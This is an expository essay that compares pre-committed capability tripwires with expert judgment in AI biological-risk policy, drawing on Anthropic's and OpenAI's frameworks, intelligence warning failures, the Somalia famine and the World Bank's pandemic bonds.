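# Capability Tripwires and Expert Judgment in Deciding When to Act on AI Biological Risk

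## Two ways to decide when AI biological risk calls for action

AI biological risk is the possibility that an AI model helps someone make and use a biological weapon that they could not have made without it. The companies that build the most capable models, and the governments that oversee them, have to decide when a model's abilities in biology call for stronger safeguards, restricted access or a halt. They can commit in advance to a specific response if a test gives a particular result, or they can let experts decide based on the evidence available at the time.

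### What a model might add

The usual version of the worry starts from a shortage of expertise. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, argues that only a small share of people have the training to develop such a weapon, and that hardly any of them would want to. A model that could stand in for the expert would give an adviser to anyone with access to it, and the number of people able to cause mass casualties would rise steeply. (Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

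Experts disagree about how close current models come to this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It also notes that a novice would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures by hand. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, also distinguishes planning from physical execution, and points out that much of the planning help a chatbot offers is already in scientific papers and online guides. Pathogens could do great harm before chatbots existed, so a developer needs to assess how much its model adds to that risk.

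The worry extends beyond novices to trained scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). This is evidence that trained people use these models for worrying work, but it does not show how much the model would have advanced that work.

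### Uplift, and why the evidence is always indirect

The name for what a model adds is uplift: how much more a person can achieve towards a harmful goal with the model than with other available means. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

A value of 1 means the model made no difference, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people alone score zero and people with the model score anything above zero, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues flag that case for the highest scrutiny, since someone who was incapable has become capable. The ratio does not show the starting level. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 5 in 100 gives the same U as a rise from 10 to 50, though the second is a much bigger change in the world.

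Uplift also depends on who is using the model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mostly gain information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can pool skills and turn information into practical capacity. State programmes may gain little in relative terms because they start from a high level, although a modest gain there could matter more in absolute terms. Uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. In a small trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection compared the help novices got from its new model, Beam, with the help they got from a rival model, Kimi K3, and saw a slight safety advantage for Beam. This comparison helps in judging whether releasing Beam adds to the existing risk, but it does not measure uplift over a search engine.

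Nobody can measure the uplift that matters most, which is how much a model would help amateurs carry out a biological attack. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment in which determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise are given basic equipment and the model, and told to produce and release a weapon. They are then compared with a group that has everything except the model. No one could run this experiment, most obviously because the participants would be making and releasing weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that researchers who study AI help with weapons development, or who publish their findings, may inadvertently break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention.

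So researchers use stand-ins, the closest of which is an uplift trial. It compares people who have a model's help with people who do not, on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot of such a trial, in which some participants had ChatGPT o1 and the internet and others had only the internet. The paper uses "real uplift" only for a gain in practical skill, as opposed to a better plan on paper, and notes that there have been few public attempts to measure it.

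Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most testing uses something simpler, such as biology questions that the model answers by itself. Karnofsky explains that answering these questions is strictly easier than advising a weapons maker, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good adviser. But a model can answer every question correctly and still be of little use to a novice at a laboratory bench. This limitation was tolerable while models did badly. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the results no longer supported a strong argument that risk was low, but didn't support a strong argument that it was high either.

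Test scores can also mislead. A low score may mean that testers did too little to draw out the model's full ability (poor elicitation), and a high score may mean that the model memorised material in training. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reviews the available biological tests and finds that no single test settles the question. Models give a lot of help with information, close to the most the tests can measure, but their help with the whole chain of steps looks low and uncertain. Decision-makers have to use evidence like this to judge the risk of a harm that no one has observed.

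### Warning before proof

Intelligence services have worked on this sort of problem for decades. Strategic warning, as they call it, means judging from incomplete signs that a serious threat is forming, early enough for someone to prepare. Grabo (2002), a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who worked mostly on warning, notes in *Anticipating Surprise* that the term has no single accepted definition. She contrasts strategic warning with tactical warning, which comes when the attacking forces are already moving. A strategic warning, she writes, is a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute "until it is too late".

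Davis (2002), writing for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, argues that analysts who wait for hard evidence usually warn too late to be useful. But if they warn without it, they may not persuade anyone, and they get a reputation for "crying wolf" if nothing happens.

A correct warning can still fail to prompt action. Grabo describes a meeting where someone recalled that analysts using her method had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed them. The warning–response gap is a failure or delay in acting after a warning, and is the subject of George and Holl's (1997) *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. Its causes include disbelief and the drawbacks of acting.

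The parallel with AI is loose in one respect, because Grabo's analysts had to infer an enemy's plans from things like troop movements and propaganda broadcasts, whereas an AI company can test its model directly. But those tests don't show who will try to misuse the model, or when.

### Tripwires, expert judgment and one test report

A capability threshold is a written description of an AI ability that its writers think calls for stronger safeguards. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. An if-then commitment adds a promise that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place or delay. A tripwire combines a capability threshold, the test that shows a model has crossed it, and the response the developer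 promised in advance.

In Karnofsky's example, the "tripwire capability" is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. The actor has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model has this capability may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. If it can't do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it. Testing for the capability is a separate problem, because measuring the 10% chance directly would take an experiment that no one can run. He suggests leaving a buffer by introducing the safeguards when tests indicate that a model is close to having the capability.

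With expert judgment, analysts decide whether to act by weighing all the evidence, without having fixed any test result beforehand as decisive. They may well use the same tests as a tripwire, but no particular result obliges anyone to act.

In a hypothetical trial, a company asks forty volunteers to do a harmless laboratory exercise, half with its new model and half with only the internet. The group with the model scores 1.8 times as high, but the groups are small, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.7. Several volunteers hardly used the model, and the company has improved it since the trial began.

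Suppose first that the company has a tripwire. Last year it published a rule that if the ratio reaches 2, it will delay release until stronger filters are ready. The result is 1.8, so the verdict (the formal decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold) is that it has not, and the company releases the model. The idle volunteers and the newer version of the model don't affect the verdict unless the rule accounts for them. If the rule had used the top of the plausible range instead of the central figure, the company would have had to delay the release on the same results. Under either rule, an outsider with the rule and the report can work out the verdict and tell if the company ignores it.

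Now suppose the company relies on expert judgment. It gives five specialists the report and everything else it knows about the model. One thinks the exercise understated the model's effect considerably because some volunteers were idle. Another thinks the exercise was far easier than the real thing. After two weeks they recommend release with the stronger filters. Their decision uses information that the rule would have excluded. But five other specialists might have approved the model outright or blocked it, and an outsider with the report could not have predicted which.

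### Where real policies mix the two

Most real arrangements combine tripwires with judgment, because developers and governments can choose between the two separately when deciding where to set the line, which tests count, who determines whether it has been crossed, and what happens if it has.

The line may be less firm than it looks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one policy whose thresholds depend on whether a model gives "material uplift" in uplift studies, and finds no definition of how much uplift is material. Someone will have to judge that when the results arrive. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 policy that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed its written thresholds. The policy instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic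 harm significantly more likely. Reflection treats the Beam trial as one piece of evidence in an overall assessment.

OpenAI combines tripwires and expert judgment in both the verdict and the response. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, Google DeepMind's framework set written thresholds but let the company choose safeguards case by case.

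Calling a whole policy a tripwire or a matter of judgment obscures how much discretion the company keeps after a threshold is crossed. That can vary widely even between two companies that publish nearly identical thresholds.

### From the first policy to late 2026

All of this is recent. The main dates are:

- September 2023: Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect on September 19, according to the version history that Anthropic (2026) maintains. It rests on if-then commitments, with stricter sets of safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI (2023) adopts the first version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18. A year after Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky counts three companies with relatively detailed frameworks and sixteen that have announced plans to establish one.
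- May 2025: Anthropic activates its first major safeguards over biological and chemical risk, known as ASL-3, with the release of Claude Opus 4. It does so as a precaution, because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI takes a similar step the same year for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and introduces Risk Reports, which are periodic public assessments of the overall risk from its models.
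- Late 2026: Written thresholds remain in place at both companies, alongside wide room for judgment about tests and verdicts. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8. The Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of OpenAI's approach, and since May OpenAI (2026) has also published a document setting out how its practices line up with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. Governments have begun to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind, which in 2023 were entirely voluntary.

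## Why warnings go unanswered, and what committing in advance changes

People with the power to act often get a good warning and do little about it. One possible remedy is to commit to a response before the evidence arrives. Most research on the problem concerns wars and surprise attacks, because historians can establish afterwards who knew what. They have found several causes, and an advance commitment affects some of them far more than others.

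### Lost warnings and ignored warnings

The best-known explanation comes from Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*, a 1962 study of the Japanese attack of December 1941. Several US agencies held parts of the evidence, but nobody at the centre put them together. Some clues got lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese move southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy rules kept still others from the people who could have used them. Wohlstetter calls the misleading signals "noise" and points out that historians tend to forget them, because the real clues stand out in hindsight.

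The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, put more of the blame on expectations. In the extracts in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he says that the US government expected trouble but spent so much effort on the obvious Japanese moves that it failed to hedge against the one Japan made.

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, doubts that better analysis, the natural remedy for noise, would help much. He traces the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He is also pessimistic about reorganising intelligence agencies. In a note on the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, he lists six reforms proposed for Israeli intelligence and gives the American counterpart of each, yet American intelligence had also failed over that war.

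An obvious weakness of studying only failures is that the same noise may have preceded the attacks that defenders stopped. Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* therefore compares failures with successes. Before both Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later, intelligence officers gave commanders relevant information. The main difference was that the commanders before Midway, especially Admiral Nimitz, were willing to believe it. Dahl concludes that stopping an attack takes precise, tactical-level intelligence and decision makers who will act on it. He blames the failure to stop the terrorist attacks he studied, including those of September 11, 2001, about equally on a lack of specific intelligence and on unreceptive leaders.

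Even a precise warning may not prompt an adequate response. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* draws on its author's experience of the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. US agencies identified the likely invasion and its timing, officials declassified the evidence unusually fast, and the CIA director flew to Moscow to deliver the warning. The author argues that the policy response still didn't match the warning. That is one participant's judgment, and nobody can show that a stronger response would have prevented the invasion, but it is hard to blame the outcome on unclear intelligence.

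Researchers on conflict prevention have started to treat warning as a form of persuasion, as in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010). *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019), a book chapter, examines when warnings get policymakers to pay more attention, change their attitudes and mobilise to prevent the harm. A warning can fail at any of these points. PeaceLab's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) finds striking parallels between conflict warnings and warnings about the coronavirus pandemic, and argues that expert warners also need to do better, instead of only blaming the leaders who ignored them.

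On this view, a commitment mainly changes when the persuading happens. Someone still has to convince a company's leaders that a certain ability would be dangerous, but they can do it a year or two ahead, when the leaders give up very little by agreeing.

### What a commitment does to each cause

Warnings are most ambiguous when they would be most useful. George and Holl note that specialists disagree about the scope of preventive diplomacy but agree that it depends on early warning. Early warnings usually have less evidence behind them than late ones, and leaders tend to respond by waiting. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, attributes surprises from the First World War to the Rwandan genocide to this habit. Planners expect vague strategic warnings to become unmistakable tactical ones, but often they never do. Wohlstetter ended her book by advising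 governments to accept uncertainty and make plans that work despite it.

A commitment sets in advance how much evidence is enough, so nobody can hold out for proof. But someone still has to judge whether the evidence has reached that threshold, and Anthropic found its own pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The argument then shifts from whether the danger is real to whether the model has crossed the threshold. That shift helps only if the threshold is easier to judge than the danger, or if the commitment also settles what to do in doubtful cases.

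In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), which compares the Pearl Harbor attack with the Cuban missile crisis, Wohlstetter instead recommends that governments refine the range of responses they prepare and make it more selective, so that they can fit the response to the ambiguity of the information. By that standard, a series of thresholds with progressively stronger safeguards is better than a single threshold with one drastic response.

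Committing in advance mostly doesn't reduce the drawbacks of acting. Stronger filters still annoy legitimate users, and a delayed release still loses revenue. A commitment does spread the work out, because a company that starts on its filters two years early has less left to do on the day of the verdict. It also makes inaction harder, since breaking a public promise is embarrassing. How much harder depends on who can change the promise. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy before the policy requires it to act, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped the implied commitment to pause unilaterally.

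The 1973 war is a particularly clear example of why people fear raising false alarms. The Israeli command had thought an attack more likely in May of that year than in October, when it came. According to Betts, who heard this privately from the scholar Michael Handel, Israel's chief of staff lost credibility when the May alarm proved wrong. In October, when he was right, he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers or sway his colleagues. Betts also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war that reached him, and said he was "only wrong twice".

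A published rule protects the person who raises the alarm. Schelling describes a watchman who knows that his superior will reprimand him for waking higher authority. He would have less to fear if he had written orders to wake them. But people will also judge the rule by its record, and Schelling's causes of surprise include an alarm that went off so often that someone disconnected it. It may be hard to tell which alarms were false. Betts cites a paradox from the historian Avi Shlaim: if a warning leads the attacker to call off the attack, the warning looks mistaken. Safeguards that quietly turn away a would-be poisoner would similarly leave little evidence that they were needed.

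Writing the rule early gives the people who write it time to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed danger, though they may still decide badly. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) reports an experiment on how much people would pay for warning signals of varying quality. People took too little account of the rising cost of false alarms when the danger was unlikely, and of the rising cost of misses when it was likely. The best explanation for the results was that people didn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. A committee writing a threshold for a rare catastrophe could make the same mistake.

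Of the reasons warnings go unanswered, diffuse responsibility is the one that a commitment comes closest to removing. Schelling describes responsibility delegated so ambiguously "that action gets lost", and contingencies that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of. A written policy can name the test, the response and the person who must make sure the response happens. Anthropic, for instance, has a Responsible Scaling Officer who takes part in decisions across the company that could weaken its safeguards. But a commitment assigns responsibility only within the organisation that made it. If one company decides that its model has crossed a threshold, no rival or government has promised to respond.

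A commitment does nothing about dangers that nobody thought of when writing it, and it could make them worse. Schelling's biggest worry was "a poverty of expectations", meaning a routine obsession with a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely. A list of thresholds could encourage this, because teams will test for what is on the list.

Betts argues that analysis and decision influence each other throughout, which poses a further difficulty for any scheme that runs in order from test to verdict to action. If a verdict triggers an expensive response, the people who would bear the expense have a reason to care what the verdict is.

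### Karnofsky's case for committing early

Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment starts from a disagreement about when AI models could advise a weapons maker. Some people expect this very soon, and others expect it in the distant future or never. Both groups can agree to the same if-then commitment, because the first expects it to bring in important safeguards before long and the second expects it to require little beyond some testing.

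Painter (2025) makes the same argument in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. He is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helps companies write these policies. Painter says people who think the dangerous abilities are far off have no reason to object, because if they are right, the policy will never require anything of them.

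This argument is persuasive, but it depends on the two groups agreeing about what the tests show. A sceptic who signs because they expect the condition never to be met may find, two years later, that the other side thinks it has been met.

Karnofsky next argues that thresholds help companies prepare. Strong safeguards take a long time to build, and a company that expects its models to reach a threshold in a few years can work backwards and staff its teams accordingly. He cites Anthropic's statement that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Painter says he has seen this happen at companies that adopt such policies. Without a policy, he says, leaders tend to regard the people who build more capable models as essential to the business and safety work as nice to have. Adopting one helps them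 see that unfinished safety work might one day delay the next model.

The commitment also avoids needless delay, because the safeguards apply only to models that have the dangerous ability. This works only if a company can show that a model lacks the ability, and Painter warned in early 2025 that this was getting harder for almost every kind of risk. His example comes from AI research, where METR had designed tasks that took human experts a full working day. Models did about as well on these tasks as the humans had in their first two hours, and he expected the models to master tasks of that difficulty soon.

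Finally, Karnofsky hoped voluntary commitments would give regulators something to copy. Companies would try out tests and safeguards, find out which were practical, and turn them into industry standards with outside audits. He thought policymakers might be able to write rules on this basis within about two years.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, explains why he wanted companies to go first. Regulators of nuclear plants and medicines deal with fairly well-defined risks, and comparable knowledge about AI could take decades to develop. A company can publish a rough policy and revise it as it learns, which is much harder for a legislature because every amendment is a new political fight. In the meantime, he suggested, governments could require companies to publish their practices and submit to audits while leaving the details to them, or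 set up institutes that can advise but not enforce.

These two papers are in tension, because a commitment has to be hard to change if it is going to make leaders act on a warning they would rather ignore, but easy to change if companies are going to learn from early mistakes. Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also thought that early commitments could include an escape clause, which would let a company stop complying if a rival without such a commitment was close to building a more capable model. Under METR's suggested wording, a company that invoked the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

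### What Anthropic's policy achieved

Anthropic had the longest experience with such a policy, and in February 2026 it published an assessment of how well the policy had met the company's hopes. It says the policy led it to build stronger safeguards. To meet its ASL-3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It says the cost was reasonable.

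OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first one, according to Anthropic, and some companies also added biological-weapon classifiers. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frameworks of this general kind.

Anthropic had less success where it needed other people to agree about the danger. It had planned to take its evidence to governments and other developers at each threshold and ask them to act too. But it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the biological threshold, and it admits that this uncertainty left it with a weak case. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The US federal government was slow to act, and Anthropic says the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

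Of Karnofsky's four steps, preparation went best. The safeguards also arrived without delaying the models for long. Regulators borrowed something from the companies, but as of February 2026 Karnofsky didn't think any government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. The agreement between optimists and pessimists held up worst. In 2024 they disagreed about when dangerous models would arrive, and by 2026 even the company testing the models couldn't tell whether they had arrived.

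All this is a company's account of its own policy, and no similar company without a policy exists for comparison. Anthropic might have built good classifiers anyway, for commercial or legal reasons. The best evidence that the policy made a difference is Karnofsky's insider description of how it worked. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, so he isn't neutral about either version.

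Karnofsky thinks the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, without something very like the original policy. Besides the research, engineers had to fit the classifiers into live products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Because leadership had publicly declared the goal, anyone who got in its way met resistance. The public commitment came close to solving the problem of diffuse responsibility that Schelling described, at least within one company. Karnofsky is still unsure whether this particular goal deserved so much effort.

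The effect on security was more mixed. The policy pushed the company to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention from many duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against skilled insiders.

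### Targets that companies can reach

In 2026, Karnofsky concluded from this experience that a public target compels an organisation to act with urgency when it is both ambitious and achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks turned out to be both. The security goal could be read in two ways, one unambitious and the other out of reach.

The next level of safeguards, ASL-4, was out of reach however it was interpreted. People generally took it to mean protecting the model weights against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leadership thought its models could well reach the abilities that would require it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in that time without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it would have much the same effect. He says the urgency disappeared. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make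 ordinary improvements and hope the requirement didn't apply soon.

He blames the mistake on how he and others set the goals. They asked which safeguards would make the risk low, and assumed that companies would object to anything impossible. They didn't expect people to treat the first version as a promise that would be very hard to revise.

He also argues that a rigid promise can commit a company to the wrong act. A company that has promised to pause once it can no longer show that its models are safe may reach that point long before it can show anyone else that they are dangerous. If it pauses then, he expects outsiders to think it is raising a false alarm and some competitors to treat the pause as an opportunity. He once hoped that invoking an escape clause would alert people to the danger, but he no longer believes it would in the current political climate. He accepts that a pause might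 be right in some cases, but he has little confidence that anyone could write down the right conditions in advance. He also expects staff who find a rule unreasonable to follow its letter and neglect its purpose.

Anthropic has replaced its old promises with a public roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress on them. The penalties for missing a goal are public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews, which are much milder than a halt to training. Karnofsky thinks they still give people a strong reason to get things done, but he accepts that it is an open question whether the new goals will have as much force as the old promises.

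The evidence for his general rule is thin, since it rests on three goals at one company. The rule also leaves out the most important situation, when the danger requires more than the company can achieve. Goals chosen for being achievable give the company no guidance then. Anthropic moved the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which no one has committed to follow. For the most dangerous models, that leaves the warning–response gap about as wide as it would be without a policy.

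### The case against flexibility

Many people who want strict commitments distrust the companies' future judgment. They expect a company to find reasons to do what suits it when the time comes, and they think vague, flexible policies leave more room for this motivated reasoning. Karnofsky grants that the worry is fair up to a point.

Betts offers stronger support for committing in advance. If leaders regularly hear correct warnings and dismiss them, the moment of decision is a bad time to decide how much evidence is enough. The company would be judging whether its old promise still made sense just when keeping it had become expensive. Outsiders might be unable to tell a sensible revision from a self-serving one, and the people making the revision might not know either.

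Karnofsky replies that strict promises distort judgment as well, because they give a company a strong reason to conclude that its model hasn't crossed the line. He also denies that flexibility means a company can change its mind at will. He began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and reaching it took a year of work. He doubts that strict wording restrains a company that cares little about the risk, since it would probably abandon the promise as soon as keeping it became a burden.

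That last argument applies only to promises that a company can abandon. A law with an outside enforcer would bind the careless company too, although a badly chosen rule would then be even harder to correct. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that AI developers should ultimately face stricter rules than they would set for themselves. His experience at Anthropic didn't change that view, and in 2026 he thought governments couldn't leave the matter to the companies.

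## What pre-agreed triggers have done in famine and epidemic response

Aid agencies and insurers have used both advance commitments, which they call triggers, and case-by-case judgment in emergencies. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) defines a trigger as a set of conditions, agreed beforehand, that determines when a response starts. A trigger works like a tripwire, but it is usually based on rainfall, hunger or deaths, and the promised response is usually money. The best-known trigger for epidemics paid nothing during an Ebola outbreak that killed almost 2,300 people. In Somalia in 2011, no trigger existed, and the money came too late to prevent a famine.

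### Somalia, 2010–2011

The United Nations declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011, and in four more over the next two months. The warnings had started 11 months earlier. According to the Chatham House report *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012), two monitoring organisations issued 78 bulletins between August 2010 and the July declaration, and gave more than 50 briefings to aid agencies and donors.

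The warnings grew more urgent as the drought developed. In early November 2010 forecasters correctly predicted that the October–December rains across East Africa would be poor, according to ENN, a nutrition network. In December a regional working group called for "preemptive action" to protect people's livelihoods. In March 2011 the US-funded FEWS NET, one of the two monitoring organisations, warned specifically of famine, according to its *When early warning is not enough* (2012).

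None of this had much effect on funding. Donors had provided $309 million for Somalia that year by the day of the declaration. A month later the total was $625 million, so they gave more in that month than in the previous seven. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) reports that the famine killed an estimated 258,000 people. Deaths had probably peaked before the declaration, according to *Facing famine*, a study of how Somalis lived through it.

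The declaration worked rather like a tripwire, although nobody had promised to respond to it. Agencies classify hunger on a five-phase scale. For the top phase, famine, at least one household in five must face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of children under five must be acutely malnourished, and more than two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day. One early-warning specialist told Bailey that, unlike in earlier emergencies, nobody argued about whether Somalia met the definition. But the definition includes deaths that have already happened, so a declaration comes too late to prevent them.

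Donors preferred this kind of evidence. In February 2011 FEWS NET had warned that poor April–June rains could cause a severe crisis, but a donor official told Bailey that this was "not useful to unlock resources". The scale's lower phases didn't help much either. Malnutrition exceeded the emergency level in many parts of Somalia every year, so donors struggled to tell a terrible year from an ordinary bad one.

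Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, agencies and early-warning organisations about why the money came late. Officials expected much more blame for spending money on a crisis that didn't happen than for waiting. The agencies could have asked for more money, but they had just finished their annual appeal and didn't want to reopen it. One interviewee said that a new appeal when the old one was only 35% funded "would have looked ridiculous".

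But he puts more weight on politics. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the worst-affected areas, and Western donors cared more about keeping aid from the group than about preventing famine. Under US law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached al Shabaab. Funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011.

Bailey recommends plans that begin with cheap steps worth taking even if no crisis follows. Donors would promise larger sums in advance and release them at agreed trigger points. He also suggests insurance that pays out when the rains fail. He expects donor governments to resist such schemes because they would lose control over the money.

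Automatic funding alone probably would not have prevented this famine. Seal and Bailey list five things agencies need to respond in time: a presence on the ground, access to the people in need, the capacity to operate, legal protection, and money, which is the only one a trigger supplies. The World Food Programme, the UN's main food agency, had left the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff, and al Shabaab then banned it. Early money might still have saved many lives through the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and the Islamic charities, which kept some access throughout.

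### Money released by a forecast

The famine strengthened the case for paying before a disaster. Governments and agencies now release some drought funding when monitored indicators pass a set level, according to *Humanitarian management of drought needs better water security data*, and the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund has a dedicated arrangement for this. Before the famine, in 2006, the World Food Programme and the reinsurer Axa Re had tried out a contract that would pay if an index of Ethiopian rainfall showed a drought. Such contracts pay on a measurement, so nobody has to assess the damage first. Madhav and colleagues say they can pay within days or weeks, whereas ordinary insurance may take months or years.

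Ethiopia's Productive Safety Net Programme faced the same drought as Somalia in 2011. In normal years it gave cash and food to about 7.6 million people. In a bad year it could reach more households by drawing first on a contingency fund worth up to 20% of its budget, then on a larger reserve for severe crises. Bailey reports that evaluators thought the programme had done a lot to keep vulnerable households from destitution, but that the larger reserve was slow to trigger. The programme was already delivering aid before the drought, so its success doesn't show that triggers work without an organisation ready to spend the money.

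Early payment has a clear drawback, which is that some forecasts will be wrong. Bailey uses a study for the British government to work out how many false alarms donors could afford. If early action costs E and a full emergency response costs R, acting on the forecast is cheaper on average whenever

probability of a crisis > E / R

In the Wajir district of Kenya, the study estimated that early action would cost $85 million and an emergency response $257 million, so acting early would save money if the chance of a crisis were above about 33%. In southern Ethiopia, the estimates were $209 million and $1,614 million, so the break-even chance was only 13%. These percentages assume that early action makes the emergency response unnecessary, which is optimistic. But they also leave out the value of the lives saved, which would justify acting on much weaker forecasts.

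### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

After the slow international response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014, the World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) to have money ready for the next epidemic in a poor country. The PEF used both a trigger and a committee. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) describes an insurance window that could pay up to $425 million, but only if an outbreak met a list of numerical conditions. It also describes a separate cash window of donors' money, which a steering body could approve for outbreaks that fell outside those conditions.

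Most of the insurance came from bonds that the World Bank sold in 2017. In exchange for high interest, investors agreed to lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions in a 386-page prospectus. *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Alloway, 2020) reports that the designers wanted to automate a decision that is normally political.

According to *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the insurance would pay $45 million for Ebola once 250 people had died, provided that at least 20 of the deaths were in a second country. The 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo passed 250 deaths many times over. But the insurance paid nothing, because only four people died outside Congo, all of them in Uganda after a family crossed the border to find treatment.

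Anyone who had read the conditions could have predicted this. During the outbreak, Artemis, a trade publication on insurance, repeatedly told its readers that investors would lose nothing unless the disease spread across a border. This predictability, which is supposed to be an advantage of a tripwire, helped the investors.

The cash window released $50 million for the same outbreak in 2019, slightly more than the first insurance payment would have been. The steering body could see that a large outbreak in one country needed money, even though it did not meet the prospectus's conditions for an insurance payment.

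Madhav and colleagues partly defend the trigger. They argue that the insurance worked as intended, because its designers meant it to cover epidemics in several countries, and that critics should have objected to the choice of event it covered. That seems right about the design, but the World Bank had promoted the scheme differently. In 2017 its president told an audience that when Ebola next appeared, "with the first case, we have a bunch of cash" to send out.

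COVID-19 did trigger the insurance. For a coronavirus, all of these conditions had to hold:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there had been at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the World Bank's member countries;
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- cases in the member countries were growing exponentially, according to an outside firm's calculation.

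A trigger that requires several conditions at once cannot go off until the last one is met. The waiting period began on 31 December 2019, when China reported the outbreak, and lasted until late March. The outbreak first met the growth condition on 31 March. The firm needed the following week's data to confirm this and dated its report 16 April, by which time almost 150,000 people had died worldwide. On 27 April the steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The last of the money did not reach them until the end of September.

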